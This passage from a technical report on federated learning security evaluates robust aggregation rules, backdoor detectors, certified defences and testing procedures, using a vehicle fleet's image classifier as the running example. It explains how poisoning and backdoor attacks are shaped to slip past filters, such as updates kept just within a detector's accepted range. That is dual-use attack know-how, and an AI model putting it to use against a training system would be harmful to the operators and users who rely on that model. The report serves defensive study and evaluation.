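| Trimmed mean | 6% | 27% | 8% | 42% |
| Median | 5% | 23% | 7% | 58% |

When each node held examples of only four of the ten digits, plain averaging withstood the attack better than either robust rule. This is not a reason to prefer averaging, because the attack targets the robust rules and a simpler attack would ruin an average.

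### Momentum and bucketing

Part of the honest spread is random noise, because each vehicle trains on a different batch of images in each round. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi proposed a remedy for this in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (2021). Each node sends a running average of its updates, called momentum, instead of the latest one:

$$m_k^{t} = \beta\, m_k^{t-1} + (1-\beta)\,\Delta_k^{t}.$$

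With $\beta = 0.9$ and noise that is independent from round to round, the spread falls to $\sqrt{0.1/1.9}$, or about 23%, of its original size. An attacker who could previously hide 1.5 standard deviations from the mean must now stay within about 0.34 of the old standard deviation to look equally normal.

Momentum only works if a node takes part often enough to build up a history, so it suits 20 drones or a group of hospitals, but not a phone that contributes to two rounds. It also doesn't remove lasting differences between nodes. For example, a night-time camera's updates will still differ from a daytime camera's after 50 rounds.

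The same paper improves on norm bounding by limiting each update's distance from the previous round's result instead of from zero. If the previous result was 1.0 and the limit is 0.5, the forged −10 counts as 0.5. The average is then 0.94, compared with 0.54 under norm bounding with a limit of 1.5.

For lasting differences between devices, the same three researchers proposed bucketing in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (2022). The server shuffles the updates, puts them into small groups, averages each group, and applies a robust rule to the averages. Suppose 30% of a large fleet has seen a new regional sign and sends +1 for some parameter, while the rest send 0. The median is 0, so the fleet never learns the sign. If the server uses random groups of three, about 66% contain at least one vehicle that has seen the sign, and the median of the group averages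 is 0.33, close to the true average of 0.30.

Bucketing lowers the tolerance for forgers, because one forger can corrupt its whole group. With 99 vehicles in 33 groups, 17 forgers in different groups control a majority of the groups. The median's limit therefore drops from just under half of the vehicles to about a sixth. Bucketing also doesn't distinguish a true regional lesson from a false one. When 30% of vehicles had seen the attacker's billboard, the median removed the false lesson, but bucketing in groups of three would restore it.

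### Accuracy without an attack

A robust rule has a downside in every round, whether or not anyone attacks. *Back to the Drawing Board* measured this downside on CIFAR10 with 1,000 nodes and uneven data. *EnCAgg* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used the same dataset with 20 nodes, each training on a single batch per round. A dash means that the study did not report the rule.

| Rule | Accuracy, 1,000 nodes | Accuracy, 20 nodes |
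|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 86.6% | 82.0% |
| Norm bounding | 86.6% | – |
| Trimmed mean | 86.6% | 81.2% |
| Multi-Krum | 86.2% | – |
| Geometric median | 84.6% | – |
| Median | 84.2% | 62.1% |
| Krum | 46.9% | 73.5% |
| FLTrust | – | 80.6% |

Krum loses almost 40 points in the larger system because it keeps one node's update and discards the rest, and when data is uneven across nodes, no single node is representative. The median loses 2.4 points in one experiment and 20 in the other, so an operator would be unwise to rely on either figure without a trial on its own data. The trimmed mean loses less than a point in both experiments.

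### The case for simple bounds

*Back to the Drawing Board* argues that low-overhead defences are enough for production systems. Norm bounding protected accuracy as well as far more elaborate rules did at the shares of compromised nodes the paper considers realistic. It doesn't reduce accuracy when nobody attacks, adds almost no work, and doesn't need an estimate of the number of bad nodes. It also works when secure aggregation hides the updates, provided each node can prove that its update is within the norm limit. However, the paper's table lists norm bounding's theoretical robustness as "not established".

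How far the argument carries depends mostly on the attacker's share. Honest updates partly cancel out, so late in training their average may be much shorter than any one of them. Say each honest update has a length of 1.5 but their average has a length of only 0.1. Attackers who send updates of length 1.5 in the opposite direction stop all progress when

$$1.5\,s = 0.1\,(1-s),\quad\text{which gives}\quad s = 6.25\%,$$

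where $s$ is their share of the nodes. At 0.1% they slow the model by under 2%, which nobody would notice. One captured drone in a fleet of 20 has a share of 5%, and it cuts the progress per round from 0.1 to 0.02. The operator also has to lower $\tau$ as honest updates shrink, because a limit that suits the first rounds is generous to an attacker later on.

### The case for stronger rules

Fang, Nabavirazavi and colleagues start from the less comfortable assumption that 20% of nodes are malicious. They answer the question in their title with a no, although what they propose, FoundationFL, is arguably a new rule itself. It works in four steps:

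1. The server notes the highest and lowest value of each parameter, which together make two extreme updates.
2. It measures how far each real update is from the nearer of these extremes.
3. It picks the update that is furthest away and adds copies of it, usually half as many as there are nodes.
4. It takes the trimmed mean or the median of everything, copies included.

The copies make the collection less varied, so malicious updates are harder to hide. On handwritten digits, the method kept the error between 5% and 7% under seven attacks, while the error with the trimmed mean alone reached 27%. With 45% of nodes malicious, the method's error was at most 12%. On CIFAR10, two backdoor attacks, split triggers and Neurotoxin, succeeded at least 84% of the time under the plain trimmed mean or median, but at most 3% of the time with the copies.

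Despite these good results, the method has weak points. In the five-vehicle example, the extremes are 1.2 and −10, so the server copies 0.9. Adding two copies lowers the median from 1.0 to 0.9, which is slightly worse. A single parameter is not a fair test, but the example shows that a forger can influence the server's choice by setting an extreme. When Fang, Nabavirazavi and colleagues had the server use only the selected update, the error went from 8% to 91% under two of the attacks, so the server can evidently pick a harmful update.

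They also assume that the attacker cannot see the copies, because the server is secure. But their attacker knows the rule and every honest update, so could work out which update the server will copy. Their proof of convergence assumes that the server makes its extra updates from a clean dataset, which the method doesn't have.

*EnCAgg* gets around the limit imposed by uneven data in another way, by assuming that the server knows a few nodes are honest. The server reduces every update to two numbers that capture as much of the variation between updates as possible. It then groups updates that lie close together, using the distance between two trusted nodes' updates to decide what counts as close, and selects the group that contains the trusted nodes' updates or lies nearest to them. A small generator model adds artificial points around the edge of that group so that honest outliers can join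 it. The server then discards the artificial points and averages the real updates in the group.

The table shows accuracy on CIFAR10 under the attack from *A Little Is Enough*. FLGuardian is a recent defence that groups updates layer by layer.

| Rule | 10% of nodes malicious | 60% of nodes malicious |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 37.1% | 16.8% |
| Median | 31.9% | 16.5% |
| Trimmed mean | 36.2% | 16.7% |
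| Krum | 73.3% | 17.2% |
| FLTrust | 56.5% | 20.2% |
| FLGuardian | 80.4% | 16.6% |
| *EnCAgg* | 81.0% | 80.7% |

Two malicious nodes among 20 (10%) made the median and the trimmed mean fail, whereas the results at 1% had been reassuring. Krum held up well, although it did worst when Baruch and colleagues first tested the same attack in 2019. FLTrust failed to recognise subtle forgeries even with its clean dataset.

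*EnCAgg* can survive a malicious majority because it has trusted nodes. No rule could be expected to do so without outside information of some kind. In the 60% test, 8 of the 20 nodes were honest, and by the paper's definition the server knew between two and four of them. An operator who can vouch for that many nodes could also train on them alone, so the method is worthwhile only if the other honest nodes would improve the model. For the carmaker, the trusted nodes might be company-owned test cars. An honest vehicle with very unusual data could still be excluded.

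The two-number summary is also an obvious target. In a model with a million parameters, an attacker can match the trusted nodes in the two directions the server examines and do damage in the other 999,998. Zhang, Yang and colleagues tested such an attack with 60% of nodes malicious. *EnCAgg* kept an accuracy of 94.7%, while the other rules reached 70% to 76%. The generator, *EnCAgg*'s most elaborate component, added only about 0.1 points in a separate test on news recommendations.

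The two camps disagree more about which attackers to expect than about which rule to use. For a keyboard app that learns from millions of phones with strict enrolment, norm bounding with capped weights is a sensible default against untargeted attacks. A small fleet has to plan for a much larger share of malicious devices. The trimmed mean or Multi-Krum does little harm there when nobody attacks, but neither is dependable against an attacker whose updates stay within the normal spread. Adding a few trusted nodes would probably protect such a fleet better than refining the rule further.

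### Layered systems

When roadside units combine the updates of nearby vehicles, the operator has to choose one rule for the units and one for the top server. Suppose 21 units serve 51 vehicles each, 1,071 in all, with equal weights. The table gives the smallest number of malicious vehicles that can push the final result arbitrarily far if the attacker can choose where to place them.

| Rule at the units | Rule at the top server | Malicious vehicles needed |
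|---|---|---|
| Average | Average | 1 |
| Average | Median | 11, one at each of 11 units |
| Median | Average | 26, all at one unit |
| Median | Median | 286, or 26 at each of 11 units |
| None; all updates go to the top server | Median | 536 |

Filtering at only one level is a poor choice. Filtering at both levels still tolerates only about 27% of vehicles being malicious, compared with half under a single median, because an attacker can concentrate its vehicles and needs none in the other ten units. If its vehicles were scattered at random, the attacker would need far more of them.

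The units may also be compromised. The top server can tolerate ten bad units out of 21 if it takes the median, but none if it averages. However, the median may also discard a whole region's update. If only the vehicles in northern Norway drive in snow for half the year, their unit's combined update will be an outlier every time, even though the updates from all those vehicles agree.

### Peer-to-peer systems

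Without a server, each vehicle has to filter the updates its neighbours send, and the share of malicious vehicles among those neighbours can be much higher than in the whole fleet. If 10% of a fleet is malicious and each vehicle has five random neighbours, about 0.9% of vehicles have mostly malicious neighbours. In a fleet of 10,000, that includes around 80 honest vehicles, whose errors can spread to others over several hops.

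A vehicle does have one advantage over a server, which is that it can trust its own model. He, Karimireddy and Jaggi (2022) built on this in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning via Self-Centered Clipping*. Vehicle $i$ starts from its own parameters $x_i$ and limits how far each neighbour can pull them:

$$x_i \leftarrow \sum_j W_{ij}\bigl(x_i + \operatorname{clip}(x_j - x_i,\ \tau_i)\bigr),$$

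where $W_{ij}$ is the weight that vehicle $i$ gives to neighbour $j$, the weights (including the one for itself) add up to 1, and "clip" shortens the difference to at most $\tau_i$. Say a vehicle's parameter stands at 1.0 and its neighbours report 0.9, 1.1, 1.2 and −10. With equal weights and a limit of 0.5, the new value is 0.94. A plain average would be −1.16. A low limit protects the vehicle but also slows the spread of anything useful that its neighbours have learned.

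*Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Federated Learning* (2024), by Fang, Zhang and colleagues, rejects distant models outright instead of shortening the difference. Under their rule, BALANCE, vehicle $i$ accepts a neighbour's parameters $w_j$ only if

$$\lVert w_i - w_j\rVert \le \gamma\, e^{-\kappa t/T}\,\lVert w_i\rVert,$$

where $t$ is the current round, $T$ the total number of rounds, and $\gamma$ and $\kappa$ are settings. It then mixes its own model with the average of those it has accepted. With $\gamma = 0.35$ and $\kappa = 1$, a vehicle at 1.0 accepts anything from 0.65 to 1.35 at the start, and only values from about 0.87 to 1.13 at the end. A forged 0.7 gets through in the early rounds and fails later. But so does an honest 1.2, and a night-time camera at 3.0 never gets through at all. Tightening the limit makes sense if the honest models converge, which uneven data may prevent.

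Both rules take the list of neighbours as given. In gossip learning, vehicles keep changing partners, and malicious ones can spread their own addresses so that honest vehicles meet them more often than they would by chance. *GRANITE* (2025), by Belal, Maouche and colleagues, addresses the choice of partners as well as the filtering. Each vehicle remembers the identities it has encountered, which makes it harder for a few attackers to crowd out everyone else by advertising themselves repeatedly. It then sets its filter's threshold using an estimate of how many of its partners are malicious. This helps against a fixed number of attackers, but an attacker who can register new identities at will could fill the vehicle's memory with them.

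## Detecting backdoors during training

A detector tries to identify malicious updates so that the server can discard them or give them less weight when it combines the devices' updates. Updates that plant backdoors are the hardest to identify.

### Why a backdoor is hard to see

*FLAME* (Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues, 2021) argues that a server can defeat untargeted attacks by testing the accuracy of each node's model. This test doesn't reveal a backdoor unless the test images happen to contain the trigger.

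The carmaker could test for the trigger only if it knew what the trigger was. A five-by-five patch of black or white pixels has about 34 million possible patterns, and the attacker can also choose the colours, the position and the label.

*Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh, 2018) points out that known defences for centralised training assume that the defender can see the data or control the participants. A federated server can do neither, so it has to look for signs of a backdoor in the updates that devices send.

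Heavy training on poisoned data tends to change an update's direction, while multiplying the update makes it longer. Nguyen and colleagues accept that an attacker who controls the training can keep both direction and length close to normal, so no detector can be sure of catching every malicious update. Their method aims to remove the ones that would do the most harm.

### Detectors from 2018 to 2024

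Fung and colleagues proposed FoolsGold, which looks for nodes whose updates are too alike, to counter an attacker with many fake nodes. In a demonstration without the defence, ten honest nodes each held images of a single digit. Two fake nodes that labelled 1s as 7s made the model read 96.2% of 1s as 7s, because they outnumbered the only honest node with any 1s. With one fake node, the figure was 35.9%.

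FoolsGold assumes that fake nodes share a goal and so push the model the same way, while honest nodes differ because their data does.

1. The server keeps a running total of each node's updates, which evens out the randomness of individual rounds.
2. It compares the directions of these totals for every pair of nodes, concentrating on the parameters that matter most to the model's output.
3. It reduces the weight of nodes whose totals closely resemble another node's.

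Suppose two fake nodes have totals of (4, −3) and (8, −5). The cosine of the angle between them is 0.996, although one is almost twice as long as the other. Two honest nodes with totals of (1, 5) and (−4, 3) have a cosine of only 0.43. FoolsGold ignores length because an attacker can change it freely, whereas changing the direction weakens the attack.

The method does not need an estimate of the number of attackers, but it can miss a lone attacker, who has no accomplice to resemble. Two honest taxis that work the same streets might look like accomplices. A phone that contributes to only two rounds has almost no history to compare. *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (2023) notes that the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of nodes. A round of 6,500 phones has about 21 million pairs to compare.

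FLAME combines three defences:

1. The server groups the nodes' models by direction and discards those outside the main group. The grouping method chooses the number of groups itself. If it always made two, an attacker could plant two different backdoors, and one of them might end up in the same group as the honest models.
2. It shortens long updates to the median length.
3. It adds random noise to the combined model to blur whatever remains of the backdoor.

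Noise alone could remove backdoors, but the amount required would seriously reduce accuracy. FLAME first filters the nodes' updates and limits their size, so it needs less noise. It assumes that fewer than half of the nodes are malicious.

DeepSight, from 2022, inspects each model for signs of what it was trained on. Dao and colleagues describe it as a way to find and exclude models with well-trained backdoors. The last layer of a classifier is especially revealing. It usually has a number for each class, called a bias, that it adds to that class's score. A training step on one image changes the bias for class $c$ by

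$$\eta\,(y_c - p_c),$$

where $y_c$ is again 1 for the labelled class and 0 otherwise, and $p_c$ is the model's probability for class $c$. If a car trains almost entirely on images labelled "speed limit 80", the bias for that class rises and the others fall. The server can therefore estimate the mix of labels without seeing an image, and treat an unusually narrow mix as suspicious. An attacker can add ordinary images to widen the mix, at the price of a weaker backdoor. An honest car that spends its life on a motorway may look guilty.

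FLDetector, also from 2022, predicts each node's next update from its past behaviour:

$$\hat\Delta_k^{t} = \Delta_k^{t-1} + H\,(w_t - w_{t-1}).$$

$H$ is an estimate, based on earlier rounds, of how a node's update changes when the shared model changes. Suppose a node's last update for one parameter was +0.04, the parameter has since risen by 0.01, and $H$ is −1. The predicted update is then +0.03. If the node sends −0.06, its update differs from the prediction by 0.09. The server flags nodes whose updates repeatedly differ from the prediction by a large amount. This method requires the same nodes to return round after round. It is better suited to detecting forged updates than false data, because a car that trains normally on mislabelled images probably sends updates as predictable as any other car's.

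BackdoorIndicator, from 2024, adds a harmless extra task to the shared model. Before a round, the server trains the model to give a certain label to images unrelated to road signs. It then checks how well each returned model still performs this task. Honest training tends to erase the task, while training a backdoor tends to preserve it, because a backdoor also ties strange inputs to a fixed label. The server doesn't need to know the trigger or the attacker's chosen label. But the method can wrongly flag honest models if their training fails to erase the extra task.

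### Scope and FAROS

A stealthy attacker leaves only small differences between malicious and honest updates, so newer detectors try to magnify them. Scope, published in 2025, raises each number in an update to a fixed power and keeps its sign. With a power of 2, 0.9 and 0.3 become 0.81 and 0.09, so the larger number goes from three times the smaller to nine times. Scope then builds a group of trusted updates, starting from a single one.

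Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *FAROS*, identify two weaknesses in this. A fixed power suits some attacks better than others, and the single starting update may be a bad one. Their method works as follows:

1. The server scales the updates to a common size and measures their spread $D_t$, the variance of their angular distances from the average.
2. It sets the power for the round to
$$\varphi_t = 1 + (\varphi_{\max}-1)\,e^{-\kappa D_t},$$
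where $\varphi_{\max}$ and $\kappa$ are settings. A small spread gives a high power, on the theory that a stealthy attack makes the updates look alike.
3. It raises every entry to that power.
4. It finds a core group of updates with the smallest total distance to all the others, and averages them.
5. It keeps a preset number of updates closest to that average and combines their original versions.

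The experiments had 200 nodes with uneven data, of which the server drew 20 per round. The table gives attack success rates on CIFAR10.

| Attack | Plain averaging | Scope | FAROS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model replacement | 65.2% | 1.6% | 0.5% |
| Training constrained to look normal | 13.9% | 4.6% | 3.4% |
| Rare inputs, with the update kept close to the shared model | 63.7% | 5.1% | 2.7% |

Both detectors did far better than plain averaging, but FAROS's advantage over Scope is uncertain. *FAROS* reports one result as 4.67% in its text and 2.67% in its table, and several other figures also disagree. None of the three attacks was designed to evade FAROS.

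The method's assumptions are also questionable. A small spread may only mean that nobody is attacking and the nodes have similar data, in which case the high power exaggerates harmless differences. Because the server keeps a preset number of updates, it also discards the rest even when every node is honest.

Attackers have also learned to design malicious updates that fall just within the range a detector accepts. In 2026, Zhao, Shi and colleagues used this approach for an untargeted attack in *Good Gradients Poison Your Model*. The attack raised the error to at least 87% on three image datasets under FoolsGold and FLDetector, but to no more than 18% under FLAME.

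### False alarms and unusual honest nodes

Suppose a fleet has 10,000 vehicles, 10 of them malicious. A detector catches 90% of malicious vehicles and wrongly flags 1% of honest ones.

| | Vehicles | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 10 | 9 |
| Honest | 9,990 | about 100 |

Only 9 of the 109 flagged vehicles, about one in twelve, are malicious. For half of the flags to be correct, the detector would have to flag fewer than one honest vehicle in a thousand. The problem is smaller when attackers make up a larger share of the fleet. With one malicious drone among 20, the same detector would average 0.9 true alarms and 0.19 false ones. But a fleet of 20 gives the detector fewer honest updates for comparison, so a 1% false-alarm rate would be harder to achieve.

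Waiting for a second flag helps if false alarms are random, because the detector would then flag about 8 malicious vehicles twice and only one honest vehicle. But many false alarms come from lasting differences between vehicles. A car in northern Norway sends updates based on snowy images all winter, and a car with a night-time camera sends unusual updates in every round. If these differences caused all 100 false alarms, a second check would flag the same 100 cars again.

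Measured false-positive rates can be much higher than 1%. Dao and colleagues found that in rounds without malicious nodes, FLDetector flagged 5% of honest updates, DeepSight 25.6%, FLAME 39.3% and BackdoorIndicator 99.1%. At FLAME's rate, a round of 10,000 honest vehicles would lose about 3,900 updates.

If a detector rejects honest updates at random, it may do little harm, since the remaining updates contain much the same information. It does more harm if it rejects the same vehicles' updates every time, because the model never learns from conditions that only those vehicles record, as with the night-time camera under the robust rules. Before relying on a detector, an operator should check how often it rejects updates from each region, camera type and time of day. A flag can justify leaving an update out of one round, but it is weak evidence for banning the vehicle that sent it.

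### Hammer and Anvil

Fenaux, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Hammer and Anvil*, offer a theory of why backdoors get past existing defences and which defences to combine. They describe an attack by its deviation, the distance between the average honest update and the average malicious one that the attack is expected to produce:

$$\delta = \lVert \bar\Delta_{\text{honest}} - \bar\Delta_{\text{malicious}} \rVert.$$

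The "anvil" is a detector or robust aggregation rule. It stops attacks whose updates deviate widely from the rest, but it must accept small deviations because honest updates also differ from one another. The "hammer" is a removal method that trains the combined model further on a small clean dataset. This erases a weakly planted backdoor, but removing a deeply planted one takes so much extra training that it replaces most of what the model learned from the nodes.

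Say the anvil stops every attack with a deviation above $\delta_1$, and the hammer removes every backdoor with a deviation below $\delta_2$. An attacker facing both can succeed only if

$$\delta_2 \le \delta \le \delta_1.$$

If $\delta_1$ is 5 and $\delta_2$ is 3, an attacker can aim for a deviation of 4. If better removal raises $\delta_2$ to 6, no deviation works. Fenaux and colleagues conjecture that some pairs of defences leave no such gap, but combining two removal methods, or two filters, doesn't close it. They argue that FLAME still has a gap because its components leave it vulnerable to many nodes that each deviate slightly.

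They tested the theory with an attacker who knows the server's rule, its settings and every honest update in the round before sending anything. Few real attackers would know this much. The reasoning comes from cryptography, where a system that withstands the strongest attacker should also withstand weaker ones. The attacks take three forms:

- Against norm bounding, the attacker scales each malicious update to exactly the permitted length.
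- Against Krum, all malicious nodes send the same model, $\alpha w_m + (1-\alpha)w_b$, where $w_m$ is the attacker's ideal model and $w_b$ the honest average. The attacker simulates Krum to find the largest $\alpha$ at which it still picks the malicious model.
- Against FLAME and Multi-Metrics, a detector that scores updates on three measures of distance, the attacker includes the detector's criteria in the training objective. The attack on Multi-Metrics also tries to make honest updates score badly.

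Fenaux and colleagues adapted the hammer from a fine-tuning method for central training that varies the step size over time. The method's large steps often ruined the parameters of federated models, so they limited the size of each gradient. The server used 2,000 clean images, slightly fewer than the 2,400 on an average node. It chose the point in fine-tuning where ordinary accuracy was highest, since a real operator can't measure the success of an unknown backdoor.

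The table shows results on CIFAR10 with 20 nodes, up to 8 of them malicious. An attack counts as successful if the trigger works at least half the time. The last two columns show results at the number of malicious nodes that broke the combination, or at 8 if no number did.

| Anvil | Malicious nodes that break it alone | Nodes that break it with fine-tuning | Attack success with fine-tuning | Accuracy with fine-tuning |
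|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | 2 | More than 8 | 13.7% | 74.9% |
| Krum | 1 | More than 8 | 26.9% | 76.0% |
| Multi-Metrics | 4 | More than 8 | 35.5% | 79.6% |
| Norm bounding | 1 | 4 | 67.9% | 83.5% |
| Median of means | 2 | 2 | 84.7% | 79.1% |

Median of means averages the updates in random groups and takes the median of those averages. Fine-tuning alone failed against one malicious node, whose attack succeeded 87.5% of the time. The three best combinations also limited the attack in two other tests, where its highest success rates were 37.9% with uneven data and 37.1% on handwritten digits. Older attacks, including split triggers and Neurotoxin, succeeded about 4% of the time or less, except for model replacement, which succeeded 21.7% of the time against the Krum combination.

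Fenaux and colleagues call the three combinations "undefeated", but this depends on the 50% threshold. A carmaker could hardly accept cars that misread a stop sign one time in three when it has a sticker on it. Accuracy was 5 to 10 points below the undefended model's 84.6%, a larger loss than the paper's phrase "minimal degradation" suggests. The paper describes attacks on 13 existing or single-type defences, but the researchers ran only seven of them. The untested attacks include those on four detectors published in 2025.

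The theory's main weakness is that it measures an attack only by its distance from the honest average. Two updates at the same distance can differ in how well their backdoors survive further training, as Neurotoxin showed. Fenaux and colleagues argue that the best attack on an anvil is also the best attack on the combination, because it gets the largest deviation past the filter. If durability depends on more than distance, an attacker who also simulates the fine-tuning might do better.

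Fine-tuning could also make the model worse at legitimate tasks that the clean images don't cover, such as reading a stop sign lettered in Inuktitut. Even so, the results are a good reason to pair a filter with backdoor removal instead of adding another filter. The carmaker could collect the clean images with its own test cars.

### Certified defences

A defence that works in experiments can still be defeated by a better attack. A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack within stated limits can change the model's answer to a particular input.

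CRFL (2021) limits the size of the shared model's parameters and adds random noise to them after each round. When the model is in use, many copies with different noise vote on the answer. Its proof gives a limit on how much the training data can change without changing the winning answer. This limit shrinks as more nodes join the attack, poison more of their data or multiply their updates further, so the proof does not cover a fixed number of bad nodes.

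A simplified version for a single round shows how the guarantee works. Suppose the server adds noise with a standard deviation of $\sigma$ to each parameter, and a share $p$ of the noisy copies answer "stop". If an attacker shifts the model by a distance $s$, the share that answers "stop" is still at least

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{s}{\sigma}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a bell curve below $z$. "Stop" keeps its majority as long as $s < \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$. If the server limits updates to a length of $\tau$, replacing $f$ of $K$ honest updates shifts the average by at most $2\tau f/K$. The guarantee therefore holds for

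$$f < \frac{K\sigma}{2\tau}\,\Phi^{-1}(p).$$

With 1,000 vehicles, $\tau = 1$, $\sigma = 0.01$ and 99% of copies classifying a sign as "stop", this covers 11 malicious vehicles, but it covers only one if the sign is blurred and 60% of copies agree.

The noise reduces accuracy. In a model with a million parameters, adding noise of 0.01 to each produces a noise vector with a length of about 10, ten times the longest update allowed. Protecting against twice as many malicious vehicles takes twice as much noise. CRFL's actual proof is more complicated, because it has to account for how an attack affects later rounds.

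Another certified design uses separate models instead of noise. The carmaker permanently divides the 1,000 vehicles into 50 groups of 20 and trains one model per group. Suppose that for a given image, 38 models output "stop", 9 output "speed limit 80" and 3 output something else. A malicious vehicle can corrupt only its own group's model, so it can change only one vote. With 14 malicious vehicles, the vote is at worst 24 to 23 and "stop" still wins, but with 15 it can lose.

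This guarantee holds whatever the malicious vehicles send, but each model learns from only 20 vehicles and will usually be less accurate. If vehicles in only three groups have seen a rare sign, the correct label for it will probably lose every vote. The car also has to run 50 models. The count of 14 includes every vehicle with corrupted data, so the guarantee doesn't cover a billboard that misleads cars in most of the groups.

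### Which methods work with secure aggregation

The detectors all compare or test individual updates, which secure aggregation hides. The other defences need only sums or the combined model.

| Method | Must the server read individual updates? | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| FoolsGold | Yes | Lasting identities and a history for each node |
| FLAME | Yes, except in a cryptographic version | An honest majority |
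| DeepSight | Yes | Honest nodes with a reasonable mix of labels |
| FLDetector | Yes | The same nodes in many rounds |
| BackdoorIndicator | Yes | Images unrelated to the task |
| FAROS | Yes | An honest majority in each round |
| Fine-tuning | No | A small clean dataset |
| CRFL | No | Many noisy copies of the model when in use |
| Voting among groups | No, only one sum per group | Permanent groups and a model for each |

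FLAME's cryptographic version uses secure multi-party computation, in which several computers compute on data that none of them can read. Any of the detectors could also run on sealed server hardware.

The three best combinations in *Hammer and Anvil* would not work with ordinary secure aggregation, because FLAME, Krum and Multi-Metrics all compare individual updates, which secure aggregation hides. Norm bounding with fine-tuning could be used with secure aggregation if each vehicle proved the length of its update, but four malicious nodes out of 20 defeated that combination.

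## Testing the defences before deployment

Researchers choose their own datasets, attackers and settings, so a defence that did well in their experiments may fail on a particular fleet of devices. An operator can test for this before deployment by simulating its own system and attacking the simulation.

### The procedure

For the carmaker, a test could run as follows:

1. Decide how many vehicles the attacker controls, and whether it can change only what they record or also their software. Set the pass mark now, before anyone has seen a result.
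2. Copy the real system, including how many vehicles the server draws, how often each one returns, how long they have to reply and how uneven their data is.
3. Train without an attack, once with the defence and once without it.
4. Run known attacks of every relevant kind: untargeted attacks and backdoors, using both false data and forged updates.
5. Run an attack designed by someone who knows the defence.
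6. Repeat everything with different random seeds, the numbers that determine which vehicles are malicious, which ones the server draws and where the model's parameters start.

For example, a defence might pass if it reduces accuracy by at most one percentage point in any region or for any camera type, and if a trigger works at most two percentage points more often than on a clean model.

### Copying the real system

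Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding FL Defenses*, surveyed 50 defence papers and found pitfalls in six experimental choices: the dataset, how it is divided among nodes, the type of system (cross-device or cross-silo), the training algorithm, the attack, and how the result is measured. About 30% of the papers used only MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that Khan and colleagues call intrinsically robust, so a weak defence can look strong on it. About 40% used simple attacks such as label flipping.

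Their own tests are open to a similar objection. The researchers usually gave the attacker 20% of the nodes, to stay comparable with earlier studies, although two of them had put the realistic share in *Back to the Drawing Board* at 0.01% for forged updates.

Whether a defence works can depend on how the data is split across devices. The benchmark study *SoK* ran 15 attacks against 17 defences on two image datasets, with even and uneven splits and two training algorithms, for a total of 2,040 combinations. In one set of runs on handwritten digits, the model defended by FLAME averaged 94.4% accuracy under forged updates when the data was split evenly, but 55.0% when it was split unevenly.

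The training algorithm also affects the results. On CIFAR10 with uneven data, Multi-Krum averaged 46.0% when each node sent a single gradient and 71.5% when nodes trained for longer before replying. Most real systems use the longer training, but according to *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, about 40% of earlier studies used the single-gradient version. The single-gradient version learns more slowly, which gives an attacker more rounds to interfere.

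Dao and colleagues report that most backdoor attacks need so much extra training that a server's time limit could exclude them. In one attack, IBA, each malicious node keeps training its trigger until the trigger works well enough on the node's own copy of the model. A simulation that waits for every node would therefore overestimate how effective IBA is against a server with a time limit.

The size of the fleet is the hardest thing to copy. Suppose an attacker controls 100 cars in a fleet of a million and the server draws 5,000 per round. On average, half a malicious car takes part in each round, and each car has a weight of 1/5,000. A simulation that draws only 50 cars can't reproduce both numbers:

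| | Malicious share | Malicious cars per round | Weight of each car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real fleet | 0.01% | 0.5 | 0.02% |
| Small simulation, same share | 0.01% | 0.005 | 2% |
| Small simulation, same frequency | 1% | 0.5 | 2% |

Under plain averaging, preserving how often malicious cars appear matters more than preserving their share, because an attacker can scale up its update to make up for a low weight. Under norm bounding, the share matters more. A test that preserves the share needs many more rounds, because a malicious car appears in only about one round in 200. The carmaker could use small simulations to find promising defences, then test the best ones with full-sized rounds.

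### Training without an attack

The runs without an attack show how much the defence reduces accuracy. Poor accuracy on a small group of devices has little effect on the overall average, so the average alone is not enough. If a model reads 90% of signs correctly for 95% of vehicles but only 40% for the rest, which have night-time cameras, its average accuracy is still 87.5%.

These runs should also include triggered images, because some triggers fool a clean model. IBA and the similar attack A3FL adjust the trigger to exploit the current shared model instead of using a fixed patch. Dao and colleagues found that such triggers reached a 60% success rate on CIFAR10 before any malicious node had sent a poisoned update. Under this report's definitions, that part of the attack is evasion, and no rule for combining updates can be expected to prevent it.

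In one test, Multi-Krum was given the exact number of malicious updates in each round and caught 82% of those sent by IBA, yet the attack's trigger still worked 100% of the time. A tester who looked only at the 100% might discard a detector that caught most of the malicious updates.

A defence also needs time to settle before the attack starts, because it changes how the model learns. Dao and colleagues began with a model trained by plain averaging, switched on the defence, and trained for another 300 rounds on CIFAR10 before starting the attack.

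### Known attacks

Dao and colleagues built their test suite, BackFed, to run published attacks and defences under the same conditions. Its first version contained 14 attacks and 17 defences, and its datasets ranged from 100 to 660,120 nodes. In the main experiments, 10% of nodes were malicious and poisoned 20 of every 64 training examples.

The table compares two ways of planting a backdoor with a fixed patch on CIFAR10. In the one-round attack, the malicious nodes scaled up their updates, as in model replacement. In the repeated attack, which ran for 300 rounds, they trained on poisoned data whenever the server randomly selected them. The figures are success rates averaged over 30 rounds.

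| Server's rule | One-round attack | Repeated attack |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 99.4% | 58.2% |
| Norm bounding | 0.0% | 48.9% |
| Trimmed mean | 0.8% | 82.6% |
| Median | 49.8% | 59.5% |
| Geometric median | 23.3% | 81.0% |
| Krum | 75.8% | 5.1% |

A tester who ran only the one-round attack would choose the trimmed mean and reject Krum. That attack's scaled updates lie far from the honest ones but close to one another, so Krum tends to choose one of them. Running only the repeated attack would lead to the opposite choice, because its unscaled updates are close enough to the honest ones to survive trimming.

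Plain averaging beat the trimmed mean in the repeated attack, which may be partly due to the server's step size. Dao and colleagues applied only a tenth of the combined update wherever a method had such a setting, and a small step slows both the planting and the fading of a backdoor. In the earlier model, where honest training gradually corrects small shifts, step size scales both the attack and the correction, so it cancels out of the long-run average. A small step does prevent one malicious update from causing a spike, which is most useful when the server draws a few nodes from a large pool and malicious ones seldom appear. In a fleet of 20 drones where the attacker is always present, a small step mainly delays the damage.

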